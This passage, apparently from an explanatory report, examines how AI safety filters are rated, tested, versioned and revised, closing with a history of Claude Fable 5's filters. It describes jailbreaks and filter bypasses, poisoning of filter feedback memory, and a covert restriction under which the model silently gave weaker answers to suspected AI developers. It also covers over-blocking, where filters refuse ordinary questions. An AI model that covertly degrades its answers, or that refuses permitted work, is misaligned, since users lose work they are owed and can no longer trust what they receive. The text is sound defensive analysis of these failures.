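- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
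- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can get hold of the technique.

The fuller draft followed in July. It adds up the four scores to give a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave CJS-4 to a hypothetical public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a harmless example of a database attack that appears in common tutorials.

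The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would be severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero for capability gain.

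In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The framework uses nearly the same four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the two documents are strikingly similar, but there is no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

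Two invented findings show how the scoring works:

| Forum criterion | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: free tools give the same result | 3: the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | 0: it works on one target only | 3: it works for two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | 3: a novice can use it with little effort | 0: an expert has to steer the model throughout |
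| Ease of discovery | 3: anyone can look it up | 0: finding it took privileged access |
| Plain sum | 6 | 6 |

A plain sum would wrongly rank the two findings equally. Finding A might attract attention but gives an attacker nothing new, while Finding B is dangerous in the hands of the few people who could use it. The Forum uses capability gain to limit how low or high the other factors can move the rating, so A stays at the bottom and B can't fall that low. Anthropic's draft would also put A at the bottom, at CJS-0. B's rating could rise overnight if somebody published the technique, even with no change to the model.

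Neither scale covers false blocks. The false block of the student with stinging eyes involved no jailbreak, but the school should probably fix it before something like Finding A.

### Criticism of the scales

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the four criteria as a solid foundation but warns that the software industry misused CVSS for years. Organisations used the scores to decide what to fix first, although a score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The article cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

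Jailbreak scores have a similar gap, because none of the four criteria covers what the model is connected to. The same technique is far more serious against a model that can operate a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft also holds that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. For AI agents, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes grading the actions an agent took, using logs that tests already produce. This method caught attacks that a simple success check had missed because they reached the same goal through a different action.

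Another problem is that a single number hides what each score contributes to it. For Findings A and B, an engineer who saw only "6" would not know whether to worry about how many people could use the technique or about what it lets them do. For this reason, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which is about the success rates researchers report for attacks, recommends giving severity, compliance and cost separately. The developer should likewise publish the four scores along with the level.

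### Developers scoring their own failures

A developer has an interest in low scores for its own model. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied that some of the published outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It responded similarly to a bypass reported by Amazon researchers, arguing that weaker models could do the same things. Later that month, Anthropic made capability gain the first criterion in its proposal.

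The criterion makes sense because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is less urgent, and the Forum adopted the same principle. But it leaves the developer a lot of room, because someone has to choose which tools to compare the model with and decide whether their results are as good. The rule that reviewers can't lower the calculated level offers little protection if the developer supplied low scores. Anthropic already uses these severity terms for its own products, reporting that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

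The main reply is that shared criteria let other people check the score. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system for payments by AI agents, offers some evidence that this can work. One person rated the threats with AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Eight independent participants then used the same criteria, and their answers led to the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%). They answered detailed questions about each threat instead of choosing a band, which makes it harder to work backwards from a desired result. A jailbreak scale could use the same method. However, the agreement rate isn't corrected for chance, and it comes from different criteria applied to a different kind of problem. People can also agree on a score that underestimates the danger.

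Outside testers are a stronger check because they can find failures that the developer hasn't looked for or would rather not report. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, using publicly documented techniques. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results support Anthropic's view of its safeguards better than Anthropic's own tests could. They aren't conclusive, though, since AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

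Independent results are still fairly scarce. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* notes that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests. Some outside findings also reach the public only through the developer. For example, Anthropic announced that the US government's AI testing centre considered Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a public programme, but Anthropic reviews the submissions.

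Resilient Cyber argues that a neutral organisation should own the scale, and prefers OWASP, a software-security group that is developing AIVSS. Resilient Cyber's writer is a founding member of the AIVSS project and so is not quite neutral, but the argument doesn't depend on which organisation is chosen. The Forum's framework improves on one company's private scale because it is a common standard that several competitors can hold each other to. But these competitors all build models that people jailbreak, so they would all benefit from a scale that made jailbreaks look less serious.

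## How is a revised policy tested, versioned and released?

Fixing one rule can change the filter's verdicts on content that nobody had in mind. When the teacher narrows the exception for course experiments, the filter may also start blocking students who only want help writing up an experiment they did last week. The school needs to catch such problems before students run into them, and to be able to restore the old version if the new one turns out worse. Pal and colleagues describe how Uber handles both.

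### Uber's release process

Each of Uber's customer-facing agents has its own policy, made up of four lists: what users may ask, what they may not ask, what the agent may answer, and what it may not answer. One language model applies all the policies, so engineers can correct most errors by editing a list instead of retraining the model.

Uber's engineers never edit the policy in use. When Uber releases a policy, software copies its four lists into a snapshot that later edits to the originals don't change. To revise the policy, an engineer clones the lists and edits the clone.

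The engineer starts from known errors. Uber divides its examples into a discovery pool that engineers can study while they write and held-out pools that they use only for testing. If the teacher reworded a rule until the filter handled 20 complaints correctly, testing it on the same 20 complaints would prove very little. Near-copies cause the same problem, so Uber keeps similar messages, messages from one conversation and variants of one attack in the same pool. It also limits how many examples can come from any one source. A language model may group the errors in the discovery pool and suggest edits to the draft, but it can't change a label or the live policy, or approve its own suggestions.

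A draft has to meet thresholds set in advance on three held-out pools. The golden pool contains clear cases that every version should get right, the adversarial pool contains attacks and difficult boundary cases, and the production pool is a sample of live traffic. For the tutor, the golden pool would include the question about salt, and the production pool might be last month's questions. Requiring all three makes it harder for a draft to pass by blocking more, which would help on the adversarial pool but hurt on the other two.

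Live traffic has no labels, so a stronger model labels each production example using the policy and the message. It is not given the filter's verdict. People then review the cases where the model and the filter disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

At Uber, a person must approve every release. The approved draft first runs in shadow mode, where it checks real traffic and records its verdicts while the old version still makes the decisions. (Browsers have a similar "report-only" mode for web security policies.) If the results look good, Uber enforces the new version on a limited scale and then fully. It uses the same snapshot throughout, so customers get exactly the policy that the reviewer approved. If something goes wrong, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous snapshot. The policy is configuration data, so none of this requires redeploying the software that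 runs the model.

The limited rollout is necessary because shadow mode can't show how people react. A student whose question the new version would block still gets an answer, so the school can't tell whether that student would have rephrased the question, complained or given up. Shadow mode also can't test a new output filter on requests that the old version blocks before the main model answers, because there is no answer to check.

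*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends the same sequence for high-risk uses in medicine and research, with a limited rollout whose stopping criteria are set beforehand. The school could give the new filter to one class for a week and go back to the old one if teachers confirm more than five new false blocks. It should choose that limit before the week starts, because it would be easy to raise it after seeing the results.

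### How much one revision helped

Pal and colleagues compared several policies on their PAGE benchmark. Without the mixed messages, it has 1,004 messages that the filter should allow and 996 that it should block:

| What the filter received | False allows | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 249 (25.0%) | 37 (3.7%) |
| An allowlist | 99 (9.9%) | 37 (3.7%) |
| The allowlist after one revision | 47 (4.7%) | 36 (3.6%) |
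| A blocklist only | 488 (49.0%) | 87 (8.7%) |
| An allowlist and a blocklist | 20 (2.0%) | 82 (8.2%) |

The blocklist did badly because about half of the messages a filter should block in PAGE are harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking assistant. It caught 87.2% of the attacks but only 14.5% of these requests. A filter that only has to stop dangerous content would let the hotel booking through, so the 49.0% result isn't evidence that blocklists are unsuitable for safety policies.

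Whether a blocklist adds anything useful to an allowlist depends on how much harm each kind of error does, though Pal and colleagues conclude that it adds nothing. Compared with the revised allowlist alone, the combination had 27 fewer false allows and 46 more false blocks. The extra false blocks would matter more in live traffic than on PAGE, because most live requests are legitimate, and about 460 more in every 10,000 of those would be blocked. But the number of attacks that got through fell from about 15 to 4 out of 500, and a bank might accept annoying many customers to get that reduction. Uber's own live policies include blocked requests as well as allowed ones.

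The revision that cut false allows from 9.9% to 4.7% was scored on PAGE, but the researchers had also used the filter's mistakes on PAGE to reword the allowlist. Uber's separate pools are meant to prevent this problem.

In an appendix, Pal and colleagues tested whether the gain holds on new messages. They split PAGE in half, scored the original allowlist on the first half, revised it using those errors, and scored the revision on the second half. False allows fell from 11.0% to 4.8%, and false blocks from 4.2% to 3.2%. Each half has roughly 500 messages to block, so false allows fell from about 55 to 24, a drop too large to be chance.

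Most of the improvement seems real, although the check could have been stricter. Each version was tested on a different half, and one half may have been easier. Running both versions on the second half would have settled that. PAGE also contains many repeated and near-identical messages, and the appendix doesn't mention keeping them in the same half.

The results for a second revision, tested on thirds of the benchmark, are less convincing. False allows fell from 5.1% to 2.7%, while false blocks rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. At that sample size, this means about eight fewer false allows and four more false blocks, which could easily be luck.

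Uber reports false block rates below 1% and false allow rates below 2% in production. These rates are hard to compare with those on the PAGE benchmark because PAGE is full of deliberately difficult cases and the paper gives no sample sizes for the production figures.

### What a version record must hold

A parent might ask in March why the tutor refused a question in January. If the school saved only the policy text, it may not be able to reproduce the refusal, because the same text can produce very different verdicts in a different setup.

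The choice of model alone can change the results. When Pal and colleagues tried five models on the most frequent legitimate requests to one Uber agent, the weakest approved 49% of them and the best approved 100%. *Safety-Flag* swapped two letters in a prompt template and found that the template matters too.

Updating the main model can make a filter's threshold wrong, even if the filter itself hasn't changed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that read the main model's internal activity, like the one in Claude Fable 5.1's filter. They set each probe's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the main model without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. It at least doubled in 10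 of the 18 and fell by half or more in one.

AUROC, a common quality check, would have missed this. It measures how reliably a classifier scores harmful prompts higher than harmless ones, and it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order of the scores and therefore AUROC stay the same, but more harmless prompts end up above a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim could restore the intended rate by choosing the threshold again on stored harmless prompts, but a developer can do this only if they have saved some.

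The text around a request also affects the verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested what happens when software adds retrieved documents to a request, as many chatbots do. The added documents flipped input filters' verdicts in 3% to 24% of cases, depending on the filter, and in 10.9% on average. Length can also decide the outcome. Uber's system rejects prompts of more than 4,096 tokens before they reach the classifier, and these make up 2.1% of its traffic. If these rejections block customers, most are probably false blocks, and the reported false-block rate of under 1% must leave them out.

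A record that lets the school reproduce a verdict should therefore contain:

- the full policy text, with its examples and any shared lists it refers to
- the exact classifier model, including the numerical precision it runs at
- the prompt template, and the way the software assembles and shortens the content
- the thresholds and reasoning settings
- the main model's version, if the filter reads its internal activity
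- any stored cases or rules that the filter looks up
- the software's response to a flag, a timeout or an unreadable verdict

It should also contain the test results, the labelled examples behind them and the name of the person who approved the release. These don't affect verdicts, but they can help the next person who revises the policy understand why an odd-looking sentence is there.

Changes to shared lists are easy to overlook. Uber keeps a central blocklist of common attacks that every agent's policy refers to, so an engineer can add a new attack once and protect all the agents. That edit can also change verdicts for an agent whose own four lists haven't changed in months.

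Uber logs the policy version with every decision. The school should do the same, but restrict who can read the records, because attackers in Pal and colleagues' tests did best when they had the exact list of allowed requests. Even then, the filter blocked over 85% of their attacks.

Even with a complete record, a school may not be able to return to an earlier version of its filter. If it rents its classifier from a company that then withdraws the model, the school can restore the old policy and template but can't reproduce the old verdicts.

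### A shadow comparison with 10,000 requests

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, compares consecutive versions by the share of requests on which their outcomes differ:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g(x) is what a version does with request x, such as answering or refusing. A high value isn't necessarily bad, because the new version may be correcting old mistakes. The developer can use the number only to see how many requests to look at.

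Suppose the school runs its narrowed exception in shadow mode on 10,000 requests, and the two versions disagree on 150 of them, so D is 1.5%. (These numbers are all invented.) Some of these disagreements may be jitter. If the old version disagrees with itself on 0.5% of requests when run twice, jitter alone could account for about 50 of them. The school should rerun both versions several times on the 150 requests and take each version's majority verdict on each request. To keep the arithmetic simple, we'll assume all 150 disagreements remain.

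Teachers then label the 150 requests under the new wording, without seeing which version allowed them:

| | Policy permits | Policy prohibits | Policy unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version blocked, new version allows | 80 (gain) | 4 (loss) | 6 | 90 |
| Old version allowed, new version blocks | 41 (loss) | 14 (gain) | 5 | 60 |

The new version has 94 gains and 45 losses. It removes 80 false blocks and adds 41, for a net reduction of 39. It also removes 14 false allows and adds 4, for a net reduction of 10.

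The new version is better overall, but the school shouldn't release it yet. If most of the 41 new false blocks affect students writing up experiments, adding one sentence to the policy might fix them. Someone should read all four new false allows, because a single serious one could be enough to stop the release. The 11 unclear cases go back to the teacher, who decides what the policy should say about them.

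The school would have learned much less by watching its block rate. If both versions had blocked another 200 requests, the old version would have blocked 290 in total and the new one 260. The rate would have fallen only from 2.9% to 2.6%, even though 139 verdicts got better or worse.

The comparison misses errors that both versions make, because it leaves out the 9,850 requests on which they agree. Suppose 150 of the 200 requests that both versions blocked were harmless. The old version then made 230 false blocks and the new one made 191. The difference is still 39, because the shared errors cancel out. The comparison measures the improvement correctly but misses 150 of the 191 false blocks that remain.

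Shared errors are likely, since the two versions use the same model and nearly the same text. The school can find the shared false blocks by reading all 200 requests that both versions stopped, which might take an afternoon. Finding shared false allows is harder. Even if teachers read 300 of the 9,650 requests that both versions allowed and found no violations, the 9,650 could still include nearly 100, so the school also needs to write its own test requests. *RADE* recommends testing every update on a fixed set of examples, which shows whether old problems have returned, and on a fresh set, which can reveal new ones.

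### Adding a rule the classifier never learned

Old traffic may contain few requests that a completely new rule applies to, so a shadow comparison can look reassuring even when the filter is ignoring the rule. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tested three trained classifiers against a policy with an added clause. Under this clause, a chatbot breaks the policy if it agrees to help with a harmful request, for example by replying "Sure, I can help with that," even if its answer contains nothing harmful.

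Two of the classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Beaver, had learned only to recognise harmful content. On one dataset, they caught violations of the new clause about twelve percentage points less often than violations of clauses covered by their training. The third, WildGuard, had been trained on violations of this kind and caught 91% of them. Classifiers like these enforce what they have already learned, so the school can't close such a gap by adding a sentence to the policy document. The result covers only one clause, and the classifiers might do much worse on a clause further from their training data.

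Sandoval and Topcu propose a correction layer that avoids retraining the classifier. A small probe reads the classifier's internal activity, estimates the chance that the classifier's verdict contradicts the policy, and reverses the verdict if it is probably wrong. Separate probes check "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. They trained the probes on examples labelled by a language model that applied the written policy.

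On the same dataset, the correction raised detection of the new clause to within 1.8 points of detection of the familiar ones. On a second dataset, detection improved but a gap remained. The correction also changed the classifiers' false-block rates. On the first dataset, Beaver's rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, while WildGuard's fell from 12.0% to 6.7%. A developer who adds such a layer has to test and record it like any other part of the filter.

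A release test that checks only whether a new version is good enough can approve one that fixes nothing. In the same study, Sandoval and Topcu simulated 100 episodes in which a new kind of harmful content appeared in the traffic. After an alarm, their system retrained the probes on a few hundred new labels and accepted the update if its results stayed within five points of the standard from before the change. An update passed in 79 episodes, but only 44 of these updates caught more violations than the probes they replaced, while 27 made no difference and 8 did slightly worse. The school should therefore also require a new version to beat the one in use on the problem that prompted the update.

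### Retraining under a numerical release rule

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains the filter of Sangfor, a Chinese security company, whenever staff confirm a new threat. Language models generate about 4,000 examples of the threat and of similar harmless content, and the software trains a new version of the filter on them. It releases that version only if the F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on each earlier threat.

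Each round starts from the original base model and uses all the training data kept so far. Engineers can therefore discard a bad version without its faults carrying over to the next one. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack that used languages with little training data, and people took over.

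The 5-point allowance applies to each round separately, so a filter could lose 5 points on an old threat in each of five rounds, pass every time and end up 25 points worse. This hasn't happened at Sangfor, where the score on the first new threat went from 96.65 to 96.24 over five later versions. Comparing each new version with the best earlier score would prevent losses from building up this way. F1 also combines both kinds of error, so a version with more false allows can still pass if it has fewer false blocks. Uber's separate thresholds for security and usefulness are safer in this respect.

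### Revising a filter from reported errors

Other systems go further and change the filter's rules in response to errors, without retraining a model or waiting for someone to rewrite the policy. An early example is *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a filter for AI agents built around checklists. When an agent is about to do something, such as move a file, one language model looks up the safety checks stored for similar actions, then adds, merges or rewrites some. A second model carries out the checks, sometimes with a tool that can find out whether, for example, the move would overwrite another file. This second model also deletes checks that are redundant or block legitimate actions. The system saves the revised list for next time.

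On a test of web tasks, updating the checklists raised accuracy from 95.6% to 99.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 67.9% to 84.1% with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy also depended on the order of the cases. When Luo and colleagues shuffled them, the standard deviation in accuracy was 8.3 points with GPT-4o-mini and 1.2 with Claude. Two copies of such a filter with identical starting settings could therefore end up enforcing different rules if they saw the same cases in a different order.

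*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses reported errors more cautiously. Its filter keeps its original model and builds up a memory of written rules. At the end of each day, a language model turns newly reported errors into general rules, such as one that people in confidential jobs may still share public information. Where similar cases have different correct verdicts, the system also writes narrow rules stating what distinguishes them. When a new request arrives, the system adds the most relevant rules to the filter's prompt.

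In LiSA, the filter uses a general rule only if there is at least a 95% chance that the rule's true accuracy is above 0.55. To calculate this chance, LiSA starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates this using the reports. If s reports support the rule and c contradict it, its accuracy follows a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, and the 5th percentile of that distribution must be at least 0.55.

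With no contradictions, the percentile is easy to calculate:

0.05^(1/(s + 1))

A rule's score is 0.22 after one supporting report, 0.549 after four and 0.607 after five, so it needs five supporting reports if none contradict it and about seven if one does. Under a plain success rate, a rule with a single supporting report would get a perfect score.

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three benchmarks, with either all reports correct or 20% of them randomly reversed. The table gives average F1 scores at the end:

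| Filter | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no memory | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| General rules only, no confidence gate | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

Removing the gate from LiSA hardly changes the average score when all the reports are correct (it falls to 0.959), but lowers it to 0.854 when 20% of the reports are wrong. The gate therefore mainly protects against bad reports, while the local rules account for more of the gain when the reports are good.

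AGrail also did poorly in a test in *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), refusing 28% to 32% of harmless agent tasks. Their own filter, which stores the conditions for blocking an attack with those for allowing a similar harmless request, refused 7% to 14%. Both comparisons come from the makers of competing systems, but AGrail did poorly in both.

### Missing, mistaken and malicious reports

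LiSA's simulation reported every error to the system. A school would hear mostly about false blocks, because students may complain about a refusal but have every reason to keep quiet about getting help to buy a restricted chemical. These reports would make the filter more permissive. LiSA lets developers require more evidence for rules that allow content than for rules that block it, which should help, although Kim and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated that this controls the balance between allowing and blocking.

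The five-report requirement is also weaker than it sounds. In the experiments, the system treats all of a day's reports as one group. It counts every report in the group that calls for the same verdict as a new rule toward that rule, even if the report was about something else. Five complaints about five unrelated refusals could therefore put a new permissive rule into use the next day. Local rules don't go through the gate. The simulation reversed reports at random, but a group of students who wanted the filter to allow something could all send the same false report.

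Choi and colleagues tested deliberate sabotage on their own filter. When 20% of the feedback was malicious and aimed to make the filter too strict, refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. When the malicious feedback aimed to let attacks through, the share of attacks that succeeded rose only slightly, from 2.1% to 2.5%. Attackers who could write directly into the filter's memory raised refusals of harmless requests to 32.1%, but they still didn't get more attacks through. Giving unvetted memory entries a tenth of the normal weight brought these refusals back to 10.8%. These results don't cover an attacker who also knows the filter's prompt.

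Uber and Sangfor both keep people in the process. At Uber, a reported error can start an investigation but never changes the live policy by itself. Sangfor requires staff to confirm each threat before retraining begins, partly to make the system hard to poison. The school could likewise have a teacher read LiSA's rules, which are ordinary sentences, and reject any that seem wrong. If the school instead let the memory update every night, it would have a new filter version every morning and would need to test it on at least the golden pool before the first lesson.

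## What happened when Claude Fable 5's filters were revised in public?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and had revised the model's filters four times by early September. The revisions often followed complaints from customers or the US government. Anthropic announced each one, so outsiders can see which parts of the filters changed and check some of the claims about the results.

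| Date | What Anthropic did | What kind of change it was |
|---|---|---|
| June 10–11 | Made a hidden restriction on AI development visible | Disclosure, and the response to a flag |
| July 1 | Blocked a bypass that Amazon had reported | Classifier |
| August 7 | Let Fable 5 answer more everyday biology and medical questions | Policy text and classifier |
| September 1 | Let a new model, Fable 5.1, look for vulnerabilities in source code | Policy text, classifier and safety margin |

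### The launch

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters on Mythos 5 and gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. For everyone else, the filters were the main barrier to hacking abilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for a general release in April.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Claude Opus 4.8 handled flagged requests instead, and the user was notified.

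The biology filter was much broader than Anthropic's earlier ones, which had covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer confident that such narrow coverage was enough. It worried about well-funded attackers doing risky research, and its new models had become good at real laboratory problems, such as predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, where they beat specialised software. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 and said it would narrow the filter later.

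According to Anthropic, the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers got higher figures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis saw a fallback on about 8% of its benchmark tasks, mostly science questions, and that Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The figures differ because each comes from a different mix of requests, and all of them include correct blocks as well as false ones.

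Users soon found that the filters wrongly blocked elementary questions, such as "What is protein?" In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that he couldn't ask Fable about its own system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. He still defended the broad filters. He argued that without them Anthropic wouldn't have released the model, and people would have used Opus 100% of the time instead of about 5%. This is a good argument for launching with filters that block too much, but it gets weaker with time, because it holds only if Anthropic couldn't yet have built better ones.

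### The hidden restriction

The system card also described a restriction that the launch announcement left out. If someone seemed to be using Fable 5 for frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large language model, Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user or switching to Opus. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage, in which Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

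Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. But a ban does little to stop the people most willing to break it, so Anthropic wanted a filter to enforce the ban.

That is a reason to restrict the work, but it doesn't explain why the restriction had to be secret. Presumably Anthropic thought a competitor who saw a notice would try again with different wording, while one who got a slightly worse answer might not realise anything had happened.

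Secrecy has the same effect on innocent users, which was the critics' main complaint. A researcher whose request the filter had wrongly flagged would get bad advice and have no reason to question it. Understanding AI reported that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". Critics also feared that academics couldn't benchmark the model, because they wouldn't know whether a low score reflected its ability or the restriction.

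Goldman (2026) collected other objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else, which would increase its power over the field. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" lent support to people who consider AI safety an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, worried for researchers who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

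The 0.03% estimate suggests that few people would have received a weakened answer, but those people would mostly have been AI developers and researchers, who are also the people most likely to test the model independently. The hidden restriction also made one of Anthropic's figures misleading. The company had said that Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in sessions with no fallback, but those sessions would have included any that the restriction weakened, since it didn't cause a fallback.

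Late on June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the restriction visible, and the next day it revised the system card. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology requests already did. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 would get a refusal with a stated category and could choose whether to send the request to another model.

The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The restriction on frontier AI development stayed in place. Mowshowitz thought the restriction was legitimate, even if Anthropic's motives were partly commercial, and considered only the secrecy a serious mistake. The change clearly helped anyone measuring the filter, because people could now notice and report false blocks.

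### Amazon's report and the suspension

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the US government that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that night and the next morning.

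Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take it down. That afternoon the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Since Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

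The letter to Anthropic didn't describe the security concern in detail, so the government's view comes mostly from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. One, familiar with the government's thinking, complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the suspension would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the report. An official added that other companies' models were less capable than Mythos, so the government didn't see them as national security threats.

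Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it argued that every developer's safeguards have similar narrow weaknesses, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so under a law with clear and transparent procedures.

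Anthropic later tested whether the bypass had exposed abilities that other models lacked. Three less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She also thought the government had overreacted, because defenders need this kind of help from AI.

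The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic judged the model's output, which seems to have been harmless enough, while the government judged the filter, which had failed within three days of launch and was meant to keep the public away from much more dangerous abilities. For the government's purposes, it didn't matter much that GPT-5.5 could produce the same output, because GPT-5.5 had no Mythos-level abilities for its filter to block.

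Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this output was not very dangerous, but they can't show how much more an attacker could have got by developing the technique further. There was some reason to worry about that, because the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during a short test before the launch. But nobody had completed one, and Anthropic said the reported technique had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Shutting off the model for all users on this evidence seems excessive, and a short pause to investigate would have been easier to defend.

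### The classifier that brought Fable 5 back

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but didn't say how many attempts it tested. Because the classifier was trained to block that one attack, the result is weak evidence of how well it would block attacks that nobody has reported yet.

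Anthropic acknowledged that the fix would make the classifier flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Some users decided that the model itself had become worse. The developer paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recounts that an outside benchmarking company found within a day that the model was the same, but the filter was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* mentions a drop of about 10 points on one benchmark since June. This is a brief second-hand report about a single benchmark, so it's a poor estimate of how much the fix affected ordinary programmers.

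Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from these figures alone whether the July version was better overall. We know roughly how often it stopped one attack that did little harm, but not how many programmers it interrupted. Anthropic may have had no real choice, since the alternative was probably to keep the model offline.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the filters from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, praised both. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the earlier filter, which the government had just treated as a national security problem. That makes it hard to say how much the retraining contributed to the decision to lift the controls. Anthropic also agreed to give the government early access to the safeguards on its most capable models, and to share any new safeguards it builds after a serious jailbreak so that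 officials can test them independently.

### Rewriting the biology constitution

The July change had made the cybersecurity filter stricter. In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology filter. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes, then retrained the classifier on examples generated from the rewritten constitution. Fable 5 could now help more people understand their symptoms, interpret lab results or study biology. It still passed on requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

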